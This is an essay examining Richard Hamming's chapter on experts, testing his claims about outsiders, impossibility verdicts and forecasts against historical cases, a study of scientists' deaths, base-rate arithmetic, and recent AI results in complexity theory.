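# Richard Hamming's "Experts" chapter and when to discount expert forecasts about technology

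## What Hamming said about experts

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and then taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. Engineers know him best for error-correcting codes, which add a few check digits to a block of data so that a machine can find and correct a wrong digit. Late in life he wrote a short chapter called "Experts" on why people who know a field well so often misjudge what is new in it. The chapter is about careers and how science changes. It does not discuss surveys of AI researchers, so applying his advice to them is an inference.

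Hamming had meant to be an engineer. According to Loomis and Potter's *Richard W. Hamming* (2002), a memorial tribute from the National Academy of Engineering, his only scholarship offer came from the University of Chicago, which had no engineering degree, so he studied mathematics. In 1945 he went to Los Alamos, where he kept the IBM relay computers running while the physicists worked on the atom bomb. He joined Bell Labs in 1946 and published his codes in 1950. In 1968 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, according to MacTutor's *Richard Wesley Hamming*.

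The chapter grew out of a course for graduate students, most of them military officers, who called the course "Hamming on Hamming". According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *The Art of Doing SCIENCE and Engineering*, about thirty students attended the 1995 course in person and between five and forty people followed it over the internet. The schedule in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming on Hamming* puts the lecture on experts on 25 May 1995, the day before one on unreliable data. The lectures became Hamming's book *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997), with "Experts" as chapter 26. Hamming told his students that the technical content was only illustration and that the real subject was a style of thinking, which they would need around the year 2020. In this chapter he warns them first about the experts they will have to deal with and then about themselves, since many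 of them would become experts.

### Specialists and their assumptions

Hamming estimates that knowledge has doubled about every 17 years since Newton's time. He says people cope by specialising, until the expert "knows everything about nothing". In his view, experts usually win arguments with generalists, because they use jargon and cite specialist results that often have no bearing on the question. But he concedes that generalists usually cannot carry a solution through, so he does not conclude that society could do without experts.

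Hamming explains why specialists miss what is new by borrowing from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the assumptions, problems and methods that a field accepts, often without stating them. Students absorb the paradigm without noticing how much they have accepted. They then extend the field and ignore contradictions, until the contradictions help cause a sudden change, after which people can ask new kinds of questions. Hamming's examples of such changes are special relativity and quantum mechanics.

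He thinks the same thing happens on a small scale. In numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate approximate answers, he preferred to build functions out of frequencies. His friends elsewhere used polynomials and teased him for years about his choice, though when he pressed them they could give no reason beyond custom. Hamming preferred frequencies because his clients at Bell Labs understood them and could learn something from the answers. But he also admits that he met the approach because he worked for a telephone company, so his surroundings had shaped his habits too.

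Hamming concludes from this that experts have two faults. They are certain they are right, and they don't ask what their beliefs are based on or whether that basis fits a new situation. His best-known advice, to seek another opinion when an expert calls something impossible, follows from the second fault. That fault is also more useful for an outsider to look for, because plenty of people who are certain are also right. It explains how careful people can be wrong in their own field, since the facts may have changed after they did their reasoning, which was sound at the time.

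Hamming uses himself as the example. The fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, is the Cooley–Tukey algorithm. He explains, with some embarrassment, that it is not the Tukey–Hamming algorithm because he had reached a conclusion about it and forgot that a later change in technology had made his reasoning invalid.

As a remedy, Hamming suggests asking the other person in an argument, "What would you accept as evidence you are wrong?" and regularly asking yourself why you believe what you do, especially where you feel surest. Neither question takes specialist knowledge to ask. A listener can watch for the observation that an expert says would change his mind, or check whether some of the grounds he gives for a belief are out of date. In the Fourier case, it might have been enough to ask what equipment Hamming was assuming.

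### The computer at Bell Labs

The chapter's longest story is about Hamming's first years at Bell Labs. His immediate bosses had succeeded by working problems out in formulas, and in their best years young women with high-school diplomas did the computing on desk calculators. Hamming writes that every one of these bosses thought the computer was beneath a real mathematician and perhaps also saw it as a competitor. He could not argue the point with them, because they might have denied believing it. They kept telling him about things they had done that his machines could not do. He kept replying, politely, that he had no interest in competing and wanted to do what they could not.

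This is one man's account of his superiors, and other records complicate it. *A History of Computing Research at Bell Laboratories (1937-1975)* (Holbrook and Brown, 1982) begins nine years before Hamming arrived. The IEEE Computer Society's *Richard Wesley Hamming*, which draws on a 1993 interview, describes him in 1947 as the laboratory's "computer evangelist", whom other researchers turned to when a problem was too large for their desk calculators. It also reports that former colleagues remembered him as egotistical and a poor listener. The resistance he met therefore seems to have come from a group of senior mathematicians. The engineers who had built the laboratory's relay computers were also experts, and they had not misjudged the computer.

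Hamming pictures progress as a curve through a space of many dimensions. Around 1935, the people who sensed the curve's direction did well and became the bosses. Then computers arrived, and the curve turned until it ran almost perpendicular to its old course. He concludes that what made a person successful "is likely to be counterproductive when applied at a later date".

The geometry alone supports a weaker claim. If the angle between the old direction and the new one is θ, a step of length *d* along the old line yields *d* cos θ of progress along the new one. At a right angle, that progress is zero, so the old skill is useless but not yet harmful. The harm comes from rank, since successful people end up in charge and direct others along the old line. Hamming also drew his curve without measuring anything, and he qualifies it with "if this picture is at all like reality".

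Hamming had vowed to be careful once he rose near the top, and he kept that vow by refusing to take part in decisions about which computers to buy, though he would give an opinion when asked. He commented, "Modesty? No, pride!" He left Bell Labs in 1976, at 61, because it was time to "let the young fellows take over", as Loomis and Potter quote him. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he once hung up a poster of the laboratory's achievements year by year, noticed that all of his fell in his first fifteen years, and tore it up.

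Hamming writes that his conclusions are "not absolute truths" but summaries of many observations. He says he looked for counter-evidence as well as confirmation and had to abandon some of his theories. Slides for the session, *Learning to Learn* (2003), state more bluntly that the experts are sometimes right and the people with new ideas wrong. They also advise against being open to everything and recommend using probabilities and common sense. The slides carry Hamming's name but are dated five years after his death, so the wording may be someone else's. Neither the chapter nor the slides give a figure for how often experts are wrong, and without one a reader cannot tell how much to discount expert opinion.

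### Do the great innovations come from outside?

Hamming says that "most of the great innovations come from outside the field", the one claim he makes that someone could in principle test by counting. If it is true, an insider's doubts about an outsider's idea deserve less weight than they usually get, though he admits that most outsiders with strange ideas are cranks. His main examples are continental drift, carbon dating and the automatic telephone.

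Hamming tells the story of continental drift as one of plain blindness, but the critics had an argument. As children, he and his future wife each read Alfred Wegener's book and saw that Africa and South America fitted together and that the rock sequences on the two coasts matched. Geologists ridiculed the idea until after the Second World War, when oceanographers found that the sea floor was spreading. Wegener was an outsider, a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy. He had suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and from the tides might move the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated, correctly, that these forces were far too weak to push continents through solid ocean floor. Continents move as parts of plates that include the sea floor.

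The missing mechanism was a good reason to reject Wegener's explanation and ask for more evidence, but a bad reason to rule out the movement itself. Geologists had accepted the ice ages long before they agreed on a cause. They explained fossils shared between continents by land bridges that had since sunk, but this also conflicted with physics, because light continental rock should not sink into the denser rock below the oceans. Magnetic patterns on the sea floor convinced most geologists in the 1960s that the continents had moved, while geophysicists were still arguing about what drives the plates.

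Hamming also leaves out the experts who took drift seriously. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed around 1930 that slow convection beneath the crust could carry the continents. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a book-length case for drift in 1937. Harry Hess, also a geologist, proposed in the early 1960s that the sea floor spreads. An outsider proposed drift and most experts were wrong about it for decades, but other experts did much of the work that vindicated it.

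Carbon dating fits the claim about outsiders better. Hamming credits physics, but Willard Libby, who developed the method in the late 1940s, was a chemist and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Living things take in radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a piece of wood or bone gives its age. Archaeologists were unlikely to come up with this method, but they used it more than they opposed it. They supplied samples of known age against which Libby could check his results, and many adopted the method during the 1950s.

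The undertaker in Hamming's telephone story was Almon Strowger of Kansas City, who is said to have suspected that operators were sending his calls to a competitor. He patented an automatic switch in 1891, and an exchange using it opened in La Porte, Indiana, the next year. Hamming calls it the first automatic telephone, "so far as I can make out", but other inventors had patented an automatic exchange in 1879. Strowger's was the one that worked commercially. The Bell companies, which had the most experience of running exchanges, relied on human operators and began to adopt his kind of switch on a large scale only around 1919.

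The examples mostly hold up as stories about where an idea came from, and two of them also involve slow insiders. But Hamming chose them because the outsider won, and this selection effect means they can't show that most great innovations come from outsiders. A fair test would be to take a list of great innovations drawn up for some other purpose and check who made them. Bret Victor's *Foreword* (2018) to a later edition of the book contains something close to such a list. It names the great work that Hamming keeps returning to, including Einstein's relativity, Claude Shannon's information theory, John Tukey's spectrum analysis, Grace Hopper's work on programming and James Kaiser's on digital filters. Apart from Einstein, who was working in a patent office, these people largely made their discoveries in their own fields.

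Much also depends on who counts as an outsider. *The genius of the amateur*, a Works in Progress essay that argues Hamming's side, includes people from another discipline, people outside the usual institutions and people early in their careers. By that standard Einstein was an outsider to physics in 1905, though he had studied physics. The essay's better evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website where 26 companies posted 166 unsolved research problems between 2001 and 2004. Solvers found answers to 30 percent of them within six months, and a solver was more likely to succeed the further his expertise lay from the problem's own field. Unlike Hamming's stories, those figures include the failures. But the companies posted problems that their own staff had not solved, so the list left out whatever insiders could do easily.

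### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Hamming's other main claim is that established experts hold a field back. The physicist Max Planck had said something harsher, that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). From 12,935 elite researchers, chosen by funding, citations, patents and honours, they identified the 452 who died while still active between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61.

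They then used a text-matching algorithm to find articles close in content to each dead scientist's recent papers, and treated each cluster of related articles as a small subfield. That gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, they built 31,142 similar subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Using a method called "difference in differences", they took the change in a subfield after the death, subtracted the change over the same years in the matched subfields, and attributed the rest to the loss.

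Articles by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent, while articles by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 15 percent. Total activity rose by about 5 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Judged by citations, the new work was unusually good. Non-collaborators' articles in the most-cited 1 percent of their year rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not grow. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, and they drew on more recent work from elsewhere.

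This is better support for Hamming than anecdote, but it also changes his picture of how the blocking works. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review federal grants, and only three had edited journals, so Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the stars were shutting people out on purpose. They think that outsiders chose not to challenge a leading figure. The rise was about 13 percent for stars cited more than the group's median, and under 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, for those cited less.

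Stars who died younger account for most of the effect, which is small and uncertain in the subfields of older stars. Hamming would not have expected this, since he blamed the old and retired so as not to become one of them. Perhaps the older scientists had already lost some of their influence by the time they died.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions with fresher ideas, but a measure of how far new papers displace earlier ones showed no radical break. They published more in the subfield and correspondingly less elsewhere, so their total output did not grow. This was ordinary biomedical research within a settled framework, whereas Hamming cared most about paradigm changes. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies of such changes had found little support for the belief that established scientists are slower than novices to accept the new idea.

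They also counted articles and grants, and did not look at what the 452 scientists had believed or predicted. An eminent scientist can keep rivals away from a subject and still be right about it, so the 8.6 percent doesn't measure how often eminent people misjudge new ideas.

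## Judging a claim that something cannot be done

Hamming's best-known advice is an old saying that he quotes without a source. If an expert says that something can be done, he is probably right, but if he says it is impossible, "consider getting another opinion". The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had published a stronger version in *Profiles of the Future* in 1962. According to Clarke's first law, when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible, "he is very probably wrong". A listener can get another opinion, as Hamming suggests, while still thinking that the expert is likely to be right, whereas Clarke tells the listener to believe that the expert is probably wrong.

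It is reasonable to treat the two verdicts differently, because an expert who says yes needs to know only one way of doing the thing, while an expert who says no has to rule out every way, including ways nobody has thought of. But experts also say yes on a hunch. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, or matrices, takes about $n^3$ steps by the school method, and computer scientists write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can reach. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that over the decades his colleagues in theoretical computer science often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω = 2. They had not found a method that achieved this, and in November 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that none exists, because ω is exactly 9/4. The early AI researchers who promised thinking machines within a generation also had no method for building them, though their mistake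 was mainly about timing.

### List the assumptions

Hamming argues for a second opinion because every proof of impossibility rests on assumptions that may not hold in the case at hand. One of his favourite examples is the textbook rule that you cannot lift water more than 33 feet. A suction pump removes air from the top of a pipe, and the atmosphere, pressing on the open water below, pushes water up the pipe until the weight of the column balances the pressure. Even with a perfect vacuum, the greatest height is *p*/(*ρg*), where *p* is the air pressure, *ρ* the density of water and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At sea level this is about 10.3 metres, or 34 feet.

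The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the water stands still and that only the atmosphere pushes it. According to Hamming, an inventor set up a standing wave in the column, which made the pressure at the top and bottom rise above and fall below its average. One valve let water in when the pressure at the bottom was low, and another let water out when the pressure at the top was high. The machine that drove the wave supplied the extra push. The Patent Office rejected the inventor's claim, so he pumped water to the roof of its building.

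Neither Hamming's chapter nor his lecture slides give a name, date or patent number, so the rooftop scene remains an anecdote. The device is plausible, since the American inventor Albert Bodine patented an oil well pump in the 1940s that worked by sound waves. Engineers also knew that an ordinary pump at the bottom of a well can push water far higher than 33 feet. The limit applied only to suction, and the patent examiners in the story were wrong to apply it to every kind of pump.

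A much larger case came in October 2026, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The task is to decide whether any of the $2^n$ possible settings of the variables meets every condition. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, so the running time must grow exponentially. Under a strong version of the hypothesis, the best possible running time approaches $2^n$ as the conditions name more variables.

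The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent divided by *n* approaches zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually beats $2^{cn}$ for every positive *c*. Both versions of the hypothesis are therefore false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found.

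Researchers had never proved either version. They used them as premises for other limits, in theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". Fortnow gives examples involving cliques, which are groups in a network whose members are all linked to one another. If the hypothesis held, finding the largest clique among *n* people would take exponential time, and finding a clique of *k* people would take roughly as long as trying every group of that size. Under the strong version, finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of *n* would take about $n^2$ steps.

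These theorems are still valid deductions, but from a false premise, so they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. Fortnow points out that some of the conclusions may still be true. The one about the largest clique is false, because *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set, which is the clique problem with links and gaps swapped, among the problems that inherit a faster algorithm. The limits on *k*-person cliques and on vectors are now unsupported but have not been disproved. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, does not get a faster algorithm this way, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

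What an expert means by "cannot" also matters. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. Someone who had said that such a refutation would produce no practical program would so far be right.

Hamming's charge that experts forget their assumptions is only partly fair here. The premise was explicit in the theorems, and Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of the strong version. He thought a disproof unlikely in the near future, and it took more than ten years.

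However, the grounds for the belief were thin. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note from about two years earlier in which he said he believed the hypothesis mainly because many people had worked on such problems without success, which he said was not mathematical evidence, and because it was his opinion. Failed attempts count for less when few people were looking for a counterexample. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that belief in a conjecture that AI overturned had probably limited people's progress on it. Something similar may have happened with 3-SAT. Two computer scientists posted simpler refutations within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one a month later. Simplifying a proof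 is much easier than finding it, but the speed of these simplifications suggests that the answer was not far beyond human reach.

Researchers are now looking for premises that the new algorithms don't rule out. Gasarch suggests conjecturing that 3-SAT needs more than $2^{n^c}$ steps for some *c* between 0 and 1, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990 that is still plausible. An outsider should ask what supports these replacements besides more failed attempts to disprove them.

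### Ask whether the reasons have expired

Assumptions can also go out of date, as Hamming's did with the fast Fourier transform. Splitting a signal of *N* samples into its frequencies takes about $N^2$ operations by the direct method and about *N* log *N* by the fast one. For 1,024 samples, the fast method takes roughly 10,000 operations instead of a million.

John Tukey, Hamming's colleague at Bell Labs, suggested the basic ideas of the fast Fourier transform to him when Hamming had an IBM Card Programmed Calculator, which took its instructions from punched cards and had little memory. The method repeatedly combines two numbers into two new ones and stores those for the next round. Hamming judged this impracticable on his equipment, and he was right. Some years later, when he had an IBM 650, which held its program in internal memory, Tukey raised the idea again. By then Hamming remembered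 only that it was one of Tukey's few bad ideas, and had forgotten that the old machine was the reason. He says a book he published in 1961 shows that he knew everything he needed for the method. James Cooley and Tukey published the algorithm in 1965.

Hamming's rule is to remember why something was judged impossible, and to check that reason again before repeating the judgment. A listener can ask an expert when he last checked. Reasons based on cost, speed or memory go out of date at a rate that anyone can estimate. For example, if a method is a thousand times too expensive and its cost halves every two years, it will become affordable in about twenty years.

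A proved limit does not become outdated in this way, but it applies only where its premises hold. For sixty years, the fastest known method for computing the Fourier transform took about *N* log *N* operations, but nobody had proved that a faster one was impossible. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's AI reduced the number of basic linear operations to about *N* times the square root of log *N* and proved that no circuit built from such operations can do substantially better.

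### Count the cases nobody remembers

Hamming calls the experts' record of declaring things impossible just before someone does them "amazing". He mentions an unnamed aviation expert who ruled out heavier-than-air flight shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The best-known candidate is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area. Doubling every length multiplies the area by four but the weight by eight. Newcomb limited his conclusion to known materials and engines. People who worked on flight were more hopeful. The engineer Octave Chanute encouraged the Wrights, and Samuel Langley was testing his own aircraft that autumn. Since Newcomb's field was astronomy, his case may not count as a failure by experts on flight.

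People tell the story because aeroplanes exist, and there is usually no story to tell when experts correctly reject an idea. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines, which would have to give out more energy than they took in, and nobody has built one since. The Academy also stopped accepting methods for dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, though Pierre Wantzel did not prove the task impossible until 1837. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), draws on a history of the problem by David Richeson, who found that people had long "known" this without a proof or even an idea of what one would look like. These people were right, though they had no better grounds than the believers in the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

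Cold fusion is a more recent case. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Physicists objected that enough fusion to produce the reported heat should also have given off dangerous radiation. Most laboratories that tried the experiment could not reproduce the heat, and nobody has a working device today.

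An invented example shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose people bring 1,000 ideas to experts, and 50 are feasible.

| | Experts reject | Experts accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Infeasible | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

A historian who studies the 50 successes will find that experts had called 20 of them (40 percent) impossible, which is enough cases for a chapter like Hamming's. But only 20 of the experts' 920 rejections (2.2 percent) were wrong. Their acceptances are less reliable, since only 30 of the 80 ideas they accept (37.5 percent) work. In this example, both halves of Clarke's law fail, and so does the first half of Hamming's saying.

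The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all ideas that are feasible, which is 5 percent here. With the same error rates, most of the ideas the experts accept would work if the base rate were above about 8 percent. More than 70 percent of all ideas would have to be feasible for most of the experts' rejections to be wrong, as they would be under Clarke's law, and that is hard to believe of the ideas submitted to a patent office.

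Counts of how often experts are wrong are rare, and they depend on who draws up the list. Gasarch says that AI refuted three of his four favourite assumptions about which problems are hard, and proved the fourth. On that list, experts look unreliable. But *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026, its AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. That figure is not an error rate for experts, because most of the problems were open questions rather than claims that something was impossible. Still, anyone who reads only the 372 solutions will overestimate how easily hard problems can be solved.

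### Decide what another opinion is worth

Hamming can reasonably answer that he never told anyone to disbelieve the expert, only to get a second opinion. That can be worth having even when the first opinion is right 98 times in 100. Suppose one decisive check can settle each of the 920 rejected ideas. Checking them all finds 20 successes, or one for every 46 checks, so it is worthwhile if a success is worth more than the effort of 46 checks. For the 80 accepted ideas, the threshold is less than three checks, so a sensible person starts there. Clarke's law can't be defended this way, because it is a claim about who is right.

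But asking a second expert does not settle the question. If he has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, he will accept 12 of the 20 feasible ideas that the first expert rejected, and about 47 of the 900 infeasible ones. An idea that the first expert rejects and the second accepts therefore has about a 20 percent chance of working, up from 2.2 percent after the first rejection. That justifies a closer look at many of these ideas, but not building most of them. If the second expert learned the same assumptions from the same textbooks, his agreement with the first adds almost no evidence, so it is better to ask someone whose reasons would be different.

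Students who follow the slides' advice to "find another expert" also need to stop at some point, because anyone who keeps asking will eventually hear yes. With the error rates in the example, asking 13 independent experts about an infeasible idea gives an even chance that at least one accepts it.

The same arithmetic helps with what Hamming presents as the expert's own dilemma. Outside every field there are many crackpots, and one of them may have the idea that changes the paradigm. An expert who ignores them all will miss it, but looking for it will probably waste the expert's career. Hamming leaves the choice to readers, asking how much they want to be among the few who matter. But some ideas take much less work to check than others, and the expert doesn't always have to do the checking. One researcher cannot investigate 920 ideas, though a large funder might. The US Patent Office does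 not ordinarily ask for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion, which leaves the inventor to show that the machine works.

Checking proofs in mathematics has become much easier. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask AI for help. An unknown author can also submit a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the author may have encoded a different theorem from the one intended, as Gasarch warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Szeider read the Lean statement for OpenAI's refutation and found it correct, for a slightly weaker bound. Reading one statement takes far less work than checking a whole proof, so an expert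 has time to look at many more strangers' ideas than Hamming could.

### Fortnow and Aaronson on P versus NP

In late 2026 two experts in the same field publicly disagreed about what AI can prove. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all the groups. P ≠ NP is itself an impossibility claim, because it means that no efficient method exists for the hardest problems in NP.

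Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about whether a proof is near. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply.

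On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s, and now they had a proof of it. The same week, AI proved that ω is greater than 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Eight days later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof has to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. He had already argued in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algebraic result does not bring a proof of P ≠ NP within reach, because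 circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary ones. A computer using random numbers can quickly tell whether such a circuit always produces zero, while the corresponding question for simple logical circuits is as hard as anything in NP.

Fortnow gives reasons that an outsider can examine, while Aaronson mostly reports a feeling, and had written the day before that he did not know when a proof would come. But Fortnow's conclusion goes further than his reasons. Nobody had a good approach as of December 2026. To extend that to a whole lifetime, he has to assume that good approaches will arrive slowly, which is the kind of assumption Hamming forgot to recheck. A reader named Patrick challenged it in the comments on Computational Complexity, arguing that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months.

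Fortnow's own record gives some reason to doubt him. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP, which he thinks needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

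Mathematicians have proved that certain techniques cannot settle the question. Gasarch explains that each of these barriers rules out only the technique it applies to. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs get around one of the barriers by using diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field.

Hamming's question about what evidence would change an expert's mind distinguishes the two forecasts better than their confidence does. Fortnow describes a result about ordinary circuits that would be the true counterpart of VP ≠ VNP. It would be weaker than the usual circuit version of P ≠ NP but still a major advance. If AI proved it, the main reason for his forecast would be much weaker. Aaronson's "not far" has no date, so no delay could show it was wrong. For now Fortnow has the better case that existing techniques fall short, but he gives little reason to think they will still fall short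 decades from now.

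## Judging a claim about when something will be done

When an expert says that something can be done, a single working example proves him right, however late it comes. A claim about when it will be done is harder to get right, because people have to finish every step on schedule, including steps nobody has thought of yet. If a project has five steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. An expert can therefore be right that a computer will one day beat every human at chess but wrong by decades about the date.

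In the first chapter of his book, Hamming tells his students to ask what is possible, what is likely to happen and what is desirable. He assigns the first question to science, the second to engineering and the third to ethics. By engineering he means the human factors that select one future from all the possible ones. A claim about timing is a claim about what is likely. Hamming thought that laws, habits, company rules, egos and inertia often decide this more than physical limits do, and someone who knows how a technology works may know little about these factors. Experts' wishes can also influence the dates they predict, so it helps to ask what they stand to gain from an early one.

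### Too soon and too late

Hamming repeats a saying that short-term predictions are always optimistic and long-term ones always pessimistic. He explains only the pessimism, which he attributes to people finding compound growth hard to grasp. Money that earns 6 percent a year doubles in about 12 years and grows sixteenfold in 48, but someone who just adds the first year's interest 48 times expects it to grow less than fourfold. His example is computing, where speed and price improved far more than most people had predicted. The five-step project suggests a reason for the optimism, since delays start at once and compounding takes years to make much difference. But Hamming doesn't say how many years make a prediction long-term, so anyone can make the saying fit almost any failed prediction afterwards.

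Hamming presents AI as a counterexample. He wrote that almost all the leaders of the field had made long-term predictions that failed. He thought these predictions were unlikely to come true within his students' lifetimes, though many would "in the fullness of time". This was also a long-term prediction, and enough time has passed to assess it along with the ones he was criticising.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

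Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs. On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke for both men at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America and made four predictions for the next ten years. Their address appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In the 1960s Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". AGIRecord, a website that lists AI forecasts, traces those words to a 1965 book. *This week in The History of AI* attributes them to a 1960 book, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

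| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | True, between 29 and 59 years late |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | 1967 | Still false |
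| Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Still false |

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match, which is close enough to what Simon and Newell meant, although it did not take his title. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians would call it central. That objection does not apply to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. As for "any work", AI can now prove major theorems, but no machine can yet do everything that a plumber or a nurse does.

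The leaders were therefore largely right about what computers could do but badly wrong about when. Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds research, suggests in a review of early AI forecasts that this was partly because many of the first researchers expected to find out how people think within a matter of years, so they didn't allow for how long that step would take. Some people who knew about the obstacles did better. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone who had read the articles about Simon and Newell's chess program recalls laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians also heavily criticized the speech.

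Simon never conceded the point. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. That is a fair defence of a claim about what is possible, but Simon had also given a date. Anyone who had planned around it would have waited another three decades for the chess champion alone.

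Hamming's prediction has not done well either. Deep Blue won two years after his 1995 lectures, in the year his book came out. A student who was 30 in that class was 61 when AI began proving major theorems. Hamming was not flatly wrong, because he named no particular forecasts in the passage and wrote only that they were "not likely" to come true in time, and the broadest of them is still unfulfilled. But he was too pessimistic about what would happen over a long period, which is the error he warned about in his saying, and he had made AI an exception to that warning.

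Judgments of the leaders' predictions have also gone out of date quickly. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, said that after about sixty years the world was still "some distance" from what Simon and Newell had predicted. That was reasonable in 2020, but six years later it needs heavy qualification. A long run of missed deadlines is a good reason to distrust the next date the same people give, but not a reason to believe any particular later date.

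### How Hamming's other forecasts turned out

Hamming recalls that in the early 1950s, after a conference session on the IBM 701, he and a group of colleagues agreed that the 18 machines IBM proposed to build would saturate the market for many years. IBM went on to sell almost 2,000 of a later model, the 650. Hamming explains that they had considered only the calculations they were already doing, not new uses. He calls the best experts of the time, a group that included him, "flatly wrong".

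Hamming remembers another of his forecasts as a triumph. In the mid-to-late 1950s he told the president and vice-presidents of Bell Labs that they were running one experiment in ten on computers, and that they would be running nine in ten before he left. They did not believe him. He writes that the share had reached somewhere between 90 and 99 percent in the 1990s, but he offers no count and doesn't define an experiment. We have only his word for the figure, and because he left in 1976, it doesn't show whether the forecast came true by his deadline.

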